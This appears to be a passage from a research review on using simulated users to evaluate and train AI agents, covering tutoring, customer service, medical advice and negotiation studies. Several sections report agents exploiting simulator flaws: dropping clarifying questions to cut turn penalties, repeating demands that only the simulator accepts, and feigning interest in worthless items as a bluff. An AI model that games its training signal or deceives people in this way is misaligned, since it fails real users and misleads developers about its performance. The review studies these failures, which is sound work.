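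In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured simulated pupils against real ones, using online chats about maths problems between human tutors and middle-school pupils. At each point in a chat, a model wrote the pupil's next message, and the researchers compared it with what the pupil wrote. When the pupil had made an error, GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt made the same error 2.2% of the time, and the best fine-tuned model did so 8.2% of the time. GPT-4.1 reached only 18.7% even when it was given a summary of how the pupil behaved in that same conversation.

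Prompted models matched pupils on whether an answer was right or wrong slightly more often than fine-tuned models did. This is weak evidence that they simulate pupils better, because pupils' answers were mostly right and the prompted models nearly always answered correctly. Fine-tuned models came closer to pupils on most other measures, but their messages were too short, averaging 2.3 words compared with 4.1 for pupils. They also sounded much the same from one simulated pupil to the next, whereas some real pupils were talkative and others persistently helpless.

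Telling a model how common each error is may be enough to make it produce a realistic mix of errors. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4 produced an implausible range of programming bugs by itself, but a realistic one when given common errors and their frequencies. This method requires data on real students, and it doesn't make the model respond realistically to teaching.

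Learning rates are harder to check. Scarlatos and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate a pupil's mastery of each skill from the conversation so far. They sorted the changes in mastery after each message into five equal groups, ordered by amount of change, and measured how close the simulated pupil's group was to the real one's, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Prompted models scored 0.81 to 0.84 and the best fine-tuned model 0.88, but picking a group at random would already score about 0.6 and always picking the middle one about 0.7. The measure also covers only one message at a time, so a simulated pupil could score well and still learn far too much over a whole lesson.

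*StudentSim* (2026) cites a study in which instructors found simulated students emotionally flat, too attentive and too sophisticated in their language. According to *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), models told to play students at a particular proficiency level still performed well on the tasks.

### Bargaining with a model

A simulated bargainer's concessions help set the price, so they directly affect the reward. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compares people and models in a negotiation where the seller could go no lower than $225,000 and the midpoint of the bargaining range was $230,000. People opened near the midpoint and settled there, holding firm for long periods and then conceding in sharp bursts. Every model playing the buyer opened at $225,000, and two of the models tended to settle at that price whichever side they played. A seller gains nothing at $225,000, so a buyer agent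 that practised against a seller that settles there could capture the whole surplus without learning to bargain.

The models erred in different directions. People scored between 0.64 and 0.72 on an index of rigidity, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 as a seller. Several models playing sellers also revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions.

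*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) describes a model buyer that offered $350, received a counter-offer of $375 and then lowered its offer below $350. The model seller still agreed to a deal. The paper suggests that a human seller would have stalled. That seems likely, but the paper did not test the move on people.

Instructing model bargainers to adopt a mood can greatly change how often they reach a deal, even when the economics stay the same. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) tested five models and found that buyers instructed to be angry won larger concessions but rarely reached a deal, while happy buyers reached the most deals and won smaller concessions. The experiment included no human bargainers, so it can't show whether anger prevents as many deals between people. A developer who adds angry customers to make a simulator more varied might therefore get an unrealistic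 number of failed negotiations.

### Whether sounding human makes outcomes valid

Zhou and colleagues measured both style and outcomes, so their data can show whether simulators with a more human style also produce more accurate outcomes. They sorted the *τ-bench* tasks into five bands of difficulty and averaged the gap between the agent's success with a simulator and with people across the bands. GPT-4o's communication style scored 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people, while groups of people compared with each other scored 87.4. Yet its average outcome gap was 0.096, close to the 0.081 between groups of people. Qwen3-235B had the most human style of the leading simulators, at 60.8, and a slightly larger gap of 0.117. The differences between the better simulators are small enough to be noise, but they give no sign that a more human style brings more accurate outcomes.

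Making a simulator more human in some respects can make its outcomes match people's less closely. In a small trial with 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to reflect how their participants had behaved. Some features moved closer to people's, but the outcome gap grew from 0.18 to 0.29. *Lost in Simulation*, however, reports that telling simulated users to be less polite reduced the gap for some of the groups whose results the simulator had matched worst.

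Realism and validity sometimes improve together. In *SimulatorArena*, giving simulators detailed user profiles made their messages more like those of real users and brought their ratings of assistants closer to people's. Suh and colleagues' experiment also supports this, since real users favored only the assistant trained with the more human-like user model.

A simulator's errors distort a comparison between agents when they affect the agents differently. Suppose one customer service agent asks for missing details and another guesses. With simulated customers who state everything in their first message, both agents solve 90% of cases. If real customers leave out a detail half the time, and the guessing agent fails whenever they do, its success rate drops to 45% while the other agent's stays near 90%. Adding typos and blunt phrasing to the simulated customers' messages might keep a detector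 from identifying them as simulated, but the two agents would still tie at 90%. A simulator that left out details as often as real customers do would rank the agents correctly, even if its phrasing were stiff and over-polite.

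## The same agents scored with simulators and with people

To measure how far simulated users distort an agent's score, researchers have to give the agent the same tasks with both simulators and people. They can measure the transfer gap with one agent. To check whether simulators and people rank agents in the same order, they need several agents, and human tests of several agents are expensive and rare.

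The earliest of five such studies, *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), tested booking systems that help tourists find restaurants and trains. The largest, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), was a randomized experiment on medical advice, run at Oxford. The other three cover customer service, tutoring and writing.

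| Study | Agents tested with people | People | Tasks | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takanobu and colleagues | 5 booking systems | 100 per system | Tourist enquiries and bookings | Task success |
| *SimulatorArena* | 9 assistants | 107 | Maths problems; emails, stories and blog posts | Rating of the assistant, 1 to 10 |
| *Lost in Simulation* | 1 service agent | About 40 in most of nine groups | 18 *τ-bench* shop tasks | Database check |
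| Zhou and colleagues | 1 service agent | 451 | 165 *τ-bench* shop and airline tasks | Database check |
| Bean and colleagues | 3 language models | 1,298, including a control group | 10 medical scenarios | Correct conditions and level of care |

### Success rates in customer service

*τ-bench* has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing the records, but only the customer knows what they want. In many earlier tests of tool use, the user supplied everything in the first message, and Yao and colleagues wanted agents to have to ask for information. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, *τ²-bench*, which adds 114 telecoms tasks in which the customer can also use tools. None of the five studies used *τ²-bench*.

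Zhou and colleagues recruited three separate groups of Americans, each of which covered all 165 tasks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Success rates were higher with most general-purpose models playing the customer than with people, but lower with all four models that developers had trained to imitate people, including UserLM-8b. The researchers attribute the lower rates to trouble following complicated briefs, since these four models did not behave more like the participants in other respects. A low success rate with a simulator may therefore be unrealistic.

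People also differ from each other, which limits how closely any simulator can match them. Averaged across difficulty bands, the gap between groups of people was 8.1 points. The gap between people and each of the 31 simulators ranged from 8.1 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 33.9 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The best simulator therefore matched people about as well as another group of people did. But finding it took 451 people, and its close match was probably partly luck, since it was the best of 31 candidates.

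*Lost in Simulation* shows that a small average gap can hide large errors. The researchers ran each shop task five times, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, with simulated success rates from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. American participants succeeded 45.2% of the time with the same agent, a gap of less than five points. The average gap within a difficulty level was 15.1 points, but errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the overall average. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated customers had always failed, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated customers had succeeded 60% of the time.

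Selecting tasks by their simulated results may explain part of the first discrepancy. A task with a long-run success rate of 30.8% with simulated customers would still fail all five runs about 16% of the time, and choosing tasks with five failures picks out such cases. Selection is a poor explanation for the second discrepancy. The success rate with simulated customers was about 68% across all shop tasks, so chance alone would tend to move tasks at the 60% level up towards that average in new runs, further from the human result.

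Conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was responsible:

| Responsible for the failure | Simulated customers | Human customers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

A developer who studies failed simulations to improve an agent would mostly see the agent's own mistakes. When the agent talks with people, misunderstandings and half-followed instructions matter more, and a better agent might catch some of them.

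Even if agents scored the same on the database check with simulators and with people, we still wouldn't know whether customers thought the agents had helped. Zhou and colleagues asked their participants after each conversation. Participants judged the task successful in 70.6% of conversations that scored 0 on the check and in about 67% of those that scored 1. Correct refusals explain some of the disagreement, because the agent usually scored 1 when customers reported that a policy had blocked their request. Customers also can't see whether the agent changed the right record, so their opinion can't replace the check.

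Simulated opinions are also a poor substitute for human ones. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale's length, but rated its task success slightly lower. A developer who replaced the database check with the simulated customer's satisfaction rating would add a second source of error to the one already in the simulated conversation.

### Differences between groups of customers

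*Lost in Simulation* compares groups by dialect, age and country. Its American participants described themselves as White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The last column gives the average gap between simulated and human success within a difficulty level.

| Group | Age | Success with people | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
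| | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 points |
| | 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 points |
| | 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English as for speakers of African American Vernacular English, after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The difference in success rates grew from 8 percentage points in the youngest group to 19 in the oldest, although the oldest group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Dialect and race coincided completely in this sample, so the study can't show that the way people wrote caused the difference. The differences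 between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

The standard simulated customer produces the same 50% figure for all nine groups. A shop that relied on this figure would be nearly right about its White American customers but would overestimate the result for its oldest Black customers by 17 points. The shop also couldn't tell whether a new version of the agent had widened the gap between these groups.

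Changing the simulator's instructions reduced the gap for some groups and increased it for others. Telling simulated customers to be less polite reduced the average gap by 6.2 points for Indian participants and by 4.9 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving simulated customers a typical local name and a home city reduced the gap by 7.9 points for India, barely changed it for Nigeria and increased it by 8.6 points for Kenya. Some of these shifts may be noise, since there were only 18 tasks. Still, a developer can't assume that naming a country in the prompt produces customers who behave like people from that country.

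### Medical advice with real and simulated patients

For the Oxford study, three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Bean and colleagues then asked members of the British public to imagine having the symptoms, choose a level of care and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group gave 600 answers.

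The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models. In another experiment, they replaced the participants with a language model instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge. This simulated patient read the scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. It did this ten times for each combination of scenario and model, for a total of 300 conversations.

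| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients consulting the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People consulting the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who consulted a model did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they did worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

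Information got lost in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, compared with 91% to 99% when they were given the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and it came up later in only 7 of those. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

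The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants then had to choose among these suggestions, and 38.7% of the conditions in their final lists were relevant, so they had little success in telling good suggestions from bad ones.

Simulated patients reproduced some of this loss. The share naming a relevant condition was 34 percentage points lower with simulated patients than with the models alone, and more than 60 points lower with people. Simulated patients showed no loss in choosing the right level of care. They also behaved far too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

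The simulation was no better at predicting which scenarios would give people trouble. Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating human accuracy to simulated accuracy across the ten scenarios. For the level of care, the slopes for the three models ranged from 0.20 to 0.33, so a 10-point increase in simulated accuracy corresponded to an increase of only 2 to 3 points in human accuracy. For naming conditions, the slopes ranged from −0.17 to −0.01. Results that are nearly all 0% or 100% tend to flatten such a line, and ten scenarios leave wide margins of error. Even so, a developer using these simulated patients would have learned almost nothing about which scenarios make it hard for people to name the conditions.

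The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. Current models might ask better questions and so lose less information. That would raise the scores with human participants, but it would not make this kind of simulated patient better at predicting them. The study tested only one patient prompt, adapted from earlier work on simulated medical conversations. Other simulators might do better.

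### Whether simulators rank agents correctly

Takanobu and colleagues used an agenda-based simulator, which works through a stack of things still to say. They added modules that turned its coded moves into sentences and the system's sentences back into codes. They ran it on each of 16 systems with 1,000 goals. A dialogue succeeded if the system gave all the requested information and found a place that met every condition within 20 turns. Five of the systems then each talked with 100 crowd workers, who judged for themselves whether the conversations had succeeded.

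| System | Success with simulator | Success with people | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.9% | 62% | 18.9 points |
| 16 | 48.5% | 23% | 25.5 points |
| 11 | 47.7% | 23% | 24.7 points |
| 13 | 40.4% | 14% | 26.4 points |
| 6 | 27.8% | 27% | 0.8 points |

System 1, a chain of separate modules with hand-written rules for choosing the next move, came first with both the simulator and people. System 6 came last with the simulator but second with people. With people, system 6's lead over systems 11 and 16 could easily be due to chance, but its 13-point lead over system 13 probably isn't. With the simulator, system 13 was ahead of system 6 by about as much.

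The researchers suggest that the scores fell because the simulator and the systems both relied on the same recorded dialogues. The simulator therefore tended to use phrases like those the systems had learned from, while people phrased things differently.

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same with ranks instead of scores. Both run from −1 to 1. Across the five systems, the Pearson correlation is 0.84, which looks like strong agreement, but the Spearman correlation is only 0.36. The Pearson correlation is high mostly because system 1 was far better than the rest. Without system 1, it drops to −0.30.

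Takanobu and colleagues report a separate correlation for each system, ranging from 0.46 to 0.72, and conclude that simulation is a valid alternative to human tests early in development. Correlations within a system don't show whether the simulator ranks the systems correctly. The conclusion still holds for a developer who wants to find a system as far ahead of the others as system 1 is.

*SimulatorArena* covers more agents and uses a different kind of simulator. Participants worked on a maths problem or a document with one of nine assistants, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o extracted a profile of each participant from the conversation, including message length, knowledge and preferences. A simulated user with that profile repeated the task with the same assistant, and GPT-4o rated the assistant. A simulated tutoring conversation cost about $0.09, compared with $5.33 for one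 with a human participant.

The researchers compared simulated and human ratings for individual conversations, for 27 groups that combined an assistant with a difficulty level or document type, and for the nine assistants overall. With the best profile for each task, the Spearman correlations were:

| Task | Individual conversations | 27 groups | 9 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths tutoring | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
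| Document writing | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The tutoring results are the best evidence of rank agreement in the five studies. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual conversations, so the correlation rises from left to right. The profiles also helped. Without them, the correlations for the 27 groups were 0.61 in tutoring and 0.55 in writing. However, each profile came from the conversation whose rating the researchers wanted to predict. A developer with a new assistant has no such conversations and must use profiles of people who used other assistants, which may work less well.

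In writing, the correlation falls to 0.37 for the nine assistants, even though the Pearson correlation for the same nine is 0.93. People gave Phi-3 medium an average of 5.92 and Phi-3 small 7.45, while the other seven assistants averaged between 8.45 and 8.82. The simulator separated the two weak assistants from the rest, which is enough for a high Pearson correlation, but it did not reproduce the order of the other seven.

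The seven assistants' average ratings were only 0.37 points apart from highest to lowest, so there may have been little real difference for the simulator to reproduce. Each average comes from 51 conversations. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, seven equally good assistants would typically end up about 0.6 points apart by chance. But the same seven were about as close in people's ratings of the finished documents, and there the simulator still reached a Spearman correlation of 0.90 across all nine assistants.

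The ranking also depends on which outcome is measured. People rated Phi-3 medium second from last as a maths tutor, at 5.67, but 78.8% of its users reached the right answer, the highest share for any assistant. That figure covers only 33 conversations, because the researchers removed those that ended after a single turn, often because the assistant had given the solution away. Participants also chose their own problems, so the assistants were tested on different ones. Even so, ratings from a simulator could match people's ratings perfectly and still not identify the tutor whose users most often reach the right answer.

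### Choosing between two similar agents

A correlation depends on which agents the researchers include as well as on how accurate the simulator is. Suppose a simulator's score for each agent is the agent's true success rate plus an error specific to that agent, and that these errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors are unrelated to how good the agents are, the expected correlation is roughly

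correlation = s / √(s² + 5²)

where s is the standard deviation of the agents' true success rates, in points. For a mixture of excellent and terrible agents with an s of 20, the correlation is 0.97. For a shortlist of similar agents with an s of 2, it is 0.37. The simulator is equally accurate in both cases.

Developers usually face the second case, for example when they compare a new version of an agent with the current one. If the errors are also independent and normally distributed, the simulator picks the better of two agents with these probabilities:

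| True difference in success | Chance of picking the better agent |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 61% |
| 5 points | 76% |
| 10 points | 92% |
| 20 points | More than 99% |

Running more simulated conversations doesn't improve these odds, because the errors don't come from sampling. The errors may be similar for two versions of one agent and partly cancel out, which would improve the odds, but only a test with people can show whether they do.

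Small differences between agents are hard to detect in tests with people too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 60% and 62%, researchers would need more than 9,000 conversations with people for each agent. None of the five studies has nearly that many, so none can show whether simulator results are right about differences this small.

Leaderboards often contain differences of this size. *SimulatorArena* ranks 18 assistants with simulated users, and its human participants never used most of them. In document writing, 17 of the 18 have interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10. The ranking clearly identifies the one weak assistant, at 5.57, but the evidence from people gives little reason to trust the order of the others on this measure.

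### Agreement before and after training

None of the five studies compared an agent before and after training against its simulator, so their correlations cover only agents that already existed.

Suppose ten service agents all ask customers for missing details and differ only in how well they use their tools. A simulator whose customers leave nothing out may still rank the ten perfectly. A developer then trains the best agent against this simulator, with a small penalty for each turn. Questions now lower the score and never produce new information, so the agent learns not to ask them. Its simulated score goes up, but it starts to fail real customers who leave something out. The perfect ranking could not reveal this problem, because the simulator's error affects only agents that don't ask, and all ten asked.

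*Lost in Simulation* warns that systems optimised for simulated users may similarly look robust while failing groups of people who communicate in ways the simulation leaves out. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. Developers who do this before training need to repeat it with the trained agent.

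## Negotiators trained against programs and tested on people

Several research groups have trained a negotiator against a program and then had it bargain with people, which shows whether the gains from training carried over. In one simple game, the effect of training on scores with people ranged from a sixfold increase to a loss of more than a third.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

In the game that Lewis and colleagues used, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. If the pool is a book, a hat and three balls, the agent might value the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at nothing, while the person values the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. If the agent takes the book and the hat, it scores 10 and the person scores 6 from the balls. The players chat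 and then separately enter the split they agreed on. Both score 0 if their entries conflict or if they give up, which the software allows after ten turns.

The team first trained a small neural network on 5,808 human dialogues to imitate people. A copy of this network then practised against the fixed original in 4,086 simulated conversations, with its own points as the reward. The team also tried planning, in which the agent drafts ten candidates before each message, simulates five continuations of each and sends the one with the highest average score. Planning also depends on the simulator, because the imitation model writes the other side's replies in these continuations.

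| Agent | Score with imitation model | Score with people | Transfer gap | Deals with imitation model | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 87.9% | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 89.9% | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 92.9% | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 94.4% | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the simulated score by 1.7 points, but the transfer gap grew by 2.1, so the score with people fell by 0.4. That drop could be due to chance, but the scores with people show no sign of the simulated gain. About a quarter of the gain from planning carried over to people. The Spearman correlation between scores in simulation and scores with people is exactly 0, so the simulator's ranking of these four agents did not predict their ranking with people.

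Lewis and colleagues conclude that agents trained with reinforcement learning outperform an imitation model in negotiations with people. This is true only of conversations that ended in a deal, where the trained agent averaged 6.4 points and the imitation model 6.2. The agent with both training and planning averaged 8.0 points per deal, but it reached a deal in 57% of conversations and needed 59% to match the imitation model's overall score. It outscored its human partners 4.6 to 4.2, whereas the imitation model lost to its partners 5.8 to 4.7. This was because the agent's partners scored less, since its own score was no higher than the imitation model's.

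The trained and planning agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. This worked better on the imitation model than on people, who often walked away with nothing rather than give in. People may have held out because they had little money at stake. Workers who produced the original dialogues earned 15 cents per dialogue, plus 5 cents for a maximum score. If the tests paid the same, refusing a bad deal cost a worker almost nothing, and people with more money at stake might have conceded more often.

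The agent with both training and planning also often opened with agreement and then made a new demand, which people found frustrating. This habit seems to come from a pattern in the human dialogues, where messages that begin with "I agree" usually come near the end and the other person rarely keeps bargaining after them. The agent probably used this opening because the imitation model tended to accept what followed. Other tactics could work on people as well. The agent sometimes feigned interest in items that were worthless to it, then gave them up as a "concession". People have no easy way to detect this bluff because they can't see the agent's values.

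The team followed every four reinforcement-learning updates with one update on human dialogues, which mostly kept the model's language from drifting. Its perplexity on real messages, a measure of how poorly it predicts them, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. The agent's bargaining with people still didn't improve, which suggests that natural language alone doesn't make a strategy transfer.

### Separating strategy from wording

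*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) splits the agent into three parts. A parser turns a message such as "How about 150?" into a coded move, propose(price=150). A manager chooses the next move. A generator then finds a message that a person wrote for a similar move and fills in the new price. Reinforcement learning changes only the manager, so it can't corrupt the sentences.

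The team used the item game and a new bargaining game based on Craigslist, a website for classified ads. A seller's utility is 1 at the listing price, a buyer's is 1 at a private target price, and both are 0 halfway between the two prices. If a television is listed at $275 and the buyer's target is $192, a sale at $225 gives the buyer about 0.2 and the seller about −0.2. If they reach no deal, both get −1. Each trained agent practised for 5,000 dialogues against a fixed model that imitated people. Human partners then rated each agent from 1 to 5 on whether it had shown reasonable human behavior.

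| Agent | Rating, Craigslist | Deals, Craigslist | Rating, item game | Deals, item game | Score, item game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.3 | 91% | 4.6 | 78% | 5.5 |
| Chooses words, imitation | 3.0 | 75% | 3.8 | 70% | 4.7 |
| Chooses words, trained for own gain | 1.7 | 31% | 1.7 | 33% | 2.9 |
| Chooses moves, imitation | 3.3 | 84% | 3.2 | 67% | 5.2 |
| Chooses moves, trained for own gain | 2.8 | 22% | 2.8 | 38% | 3.3 |
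| Chooses moves, imitation plus rules | 3.6 | 75% | 4.2 | 72% | 5.2 |

The split largely solved the language problem. The agent that chose words had become so repetitive that three sentences made up 81.6% of its Craigslist messages. The agent that chose moves wrote more varied messages, and people rated it 2.8, compared with 1.7 for the agent that chose words.

The agent learned to insist on its price, because the imitation model often agreed after a few turns. People got annoyed and left. On the Craigslist task, He and colleagues report a perfect average utility of 1.00 for this agent, but that can only be an average over completed sales, since 78% of its negotiations failed. Counting each failure as −1, as in training, lowers its average to −0.56, compared with −0.11 for the untrained version and −0.08 for the version with rules.

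The team also trained agents to minimise the difference between the two sides' utilities, but this mostly made their deals with people less fair. On Craigslist, the difference rose after training from 0.12 to 0.56 for the agent that chose moves and from 0.64 to 1.24 for the agent that chose words. In the item game, the training made the agent that chose words slightly fairer but the agent that chose moves much less fair.

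The hand-written rules worked better. On Craigslist, they required the agent to split the difference between the two current proposals and refuse anything worse than its limit. The rules reflected the fact that a small compromise keeps people negotiating, which the simulator did not capture.

### Self-play under three objectives

Liao and colleagues returned to the item game in 2024 with GPT-3.5, a general language model. They varied how much each player cares about the other's points:

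reward = own points + λ × partner's points

When λ is 0, the game is the original one, which mixes conflict and cooperation, and a player who gets 10 points while the partner gets 6 receives a reward of 10. When λ is 1, the players are a team, and the same result gives a reward of 16. When λ is −1, one side gains exactly what the other loses, and the reward is 4.

In each of up to ten rounds of training, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers trained the model on the transcripts with above-average rewards. Both sides therefore improved together, whereas Lewis and colleagues had kept the opponent fixed. Sixty crowd workers then had 1,175 conversations in total with versions of the model.

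| Objective | Score in self-play, before and after | Score with people, before and after | Deals with people, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (λ = 0) | 0.4, 5.8 | 0.8, 4.9 | 13.3%, 76.5% |
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7, 12.1 | 4.6, 11.6 | 32.7%, 64.0% |

Most of these large gains transferred, but the model started out barely able to play. It reached a valid deal with a copy of itself in only 6.8% of games. It often failed because it invented items or entered a split that contradicted the conversation. In the mixed game, training cut the share of inconsistent messages from 27% to 6%, and a model that makes fewer such errors will do better with any partner.

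Training improved the model's bargaining against its own copy, but this skill did not transfer to people. Over games that ended in a deal, the correlation between rounds of training and score was 0.34 in self-play but −0.04 in the mixed game with people. Over all mixed games with people, including those that ended without a deal, the correlation was 0.29.

In its final results with people, the trained model scored 4.9 points and reached deals in 76.5% of games, almost the same as Lewis and colleagues' imitation model. The comparison is rough because the workers and their pay differed, but GPT-3.5 seems to have learned about as much from self-play as a small network had learned from imitating people in 2017.

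Gains were smaller when the model was already competent before self-play. A version trained on 300 human dialogues scored 4.8 with people, and two rounds of self-play raised this to 5.7. Another version was first trained on games that GPT-4 had played against itself. Its score with people rose from 4.2 to 5.8 in two rounds, then dropped to 3.6 in the third. Its self-play score fell only from 5.8 to 5.6 in that round, so a developer tracking only self-play would have had almost no warning of the drop.

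The strictly competitive version failed to reach a deal in about 95% of preliminary games with people. The model had learned to enter its opponent's share of the items instead of its own. Two copies that both do this still produce matching entries, because each fills in the other's share. A person enters their own share, so both entries describe the same items and the deal fails. The model also did badly against GPT-4, so a test with an unfamiliar program would have revealed this problem.

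The usual guarantee for zero-sum games is of little use in this one, because an agent can meet it without ever reaching an agreement. A player who claims every item can never score below 0, which is also the score for no deal.

### Conventions in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players move at the same time, and they need each other's help to make progress. Two allies may be able to attack from either the north or the south, but the attack can work only if both choose the same direction. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages and have to infer each other's plans from their moves.

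*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play. In a two-player, zero-sum version of the game, DORA averaged 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players. However, a program trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of the time. The human players had been free to practise against DORA but evidently did not find the same weaknesses.

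In the seven-player game, equally good players average 14.3% of the points. One DORA against six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games, scored 11.0%, while one SearchBot against six DORAs scored 1.1%. The researchers also trained a second DORA from a different random start. When one version played against six copies of the other, it scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which was alone. The same training method had apparently produced two incompatible sets of conventions, so there was little reason to expect either to be compatible with people's.

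Bakhtin and colleagues kept self-play close to human play with a penalty:

value of a policy = expected reward − λ × distance from human play

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when a policy often does things that people rarely do. An imitation model approximates human play.

In the earlier example, a seller who repeats a $90 price gains $21 in simulation but loses $15 with people. Suppose human sellers do this in 1% of conversations. With λ at $10, the best policy in simulation repeats the price in about 8% of conversations and loses about $1 per conversation with real buyers. With λ at $3, it repeats the price in about 92% of conversations and loses about $14. The penalty limits simulator exploitation only if it is strong enough, but a strong penalty also discourages rare moves that would work well on people.

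Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. The table also shows how the agents did against a mixed population of other programs.

| Agent | How it trained | Score against programs | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, stronger pull towards human play | 28% | 27% |
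| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, weaker pull towards human play | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | Against a fixed imitation of people | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 13% |

DORA scored about half as much as the two Diplodocus agents, a difference that is probably not due to chance. BRBot's lower score could be, since each agent played only 50 games. BRBot's result shows that an agent trained against a static imitation of people can do well with real people. However, the tournament included no pure imitation agent, so its results don't show how much BRBot gained from its training.

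The mixed population of programs ranked the agents in nearly the same order as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.8. Four agents are too few to establish much, but the correlation is far higher than the 0 in Lewis and colleagues' experiment, where the program that scored the agents was also the one they had learned to beat.

Cicero plays the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate by private message. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that it played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, while its opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. It sent and received an average of 292 messages per game.

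Cicero's language model learned from the messages in about 40,000 human games. Self-play trained only the part that plans moves, and penalized it for straying from human play. Simulating the conversations as well would have taken too much computation. During a game, the planner chooses moves for Cicero and its partner, the language model writes a message to match, and filters remove nonsense and messages that would harm Cicero's position. This resembles He and colleagues' division between strategy and wording. Cicero's success is therefore good evidence for combining self-play with human data, but not for rewarding an agent for its results in simulated conversations.

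### Opponents written by other people

Researchers can also ask people to write their negotiation strategies as programs instead of trying to imitate them. Lin, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Facilitating the Evaluation of Automated Negotiators Using Peer Designed Agents*, had students write more than 50 of these programs, called peer-designed agents. The researchers then compared how expert-built automated negotiators did against these programs and against people, in experiments with more than 300 human participants.

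Two of the negotiators, KBAgent and QOAgent, bargained over a job contract and over a tobacco treaty between England and Zimbabwe. Participants exchanged structured offers, not free text. Each role has its own scoring scale.

| Role | KBAgent against programs | QOAgent against programs | KBAgent with people | QOAgent with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | 437.7 | 466.1 | 472.8 | 417.4 |
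| Job candidate | 415.8 | 396.8 | 482.7 | 397.8 |
| England | 720.0 | 663.4 | 620.5 | 384.9 |
| Zimbabwe | −14.5 | −36.5 | 181.8 | 35.3 |

In three of the four roles, the negotiator that did better against the student programs also did better with people, but the size of its lead differed greatly. As England, KBAgent led by 57 points against the programs and by 236 with people.

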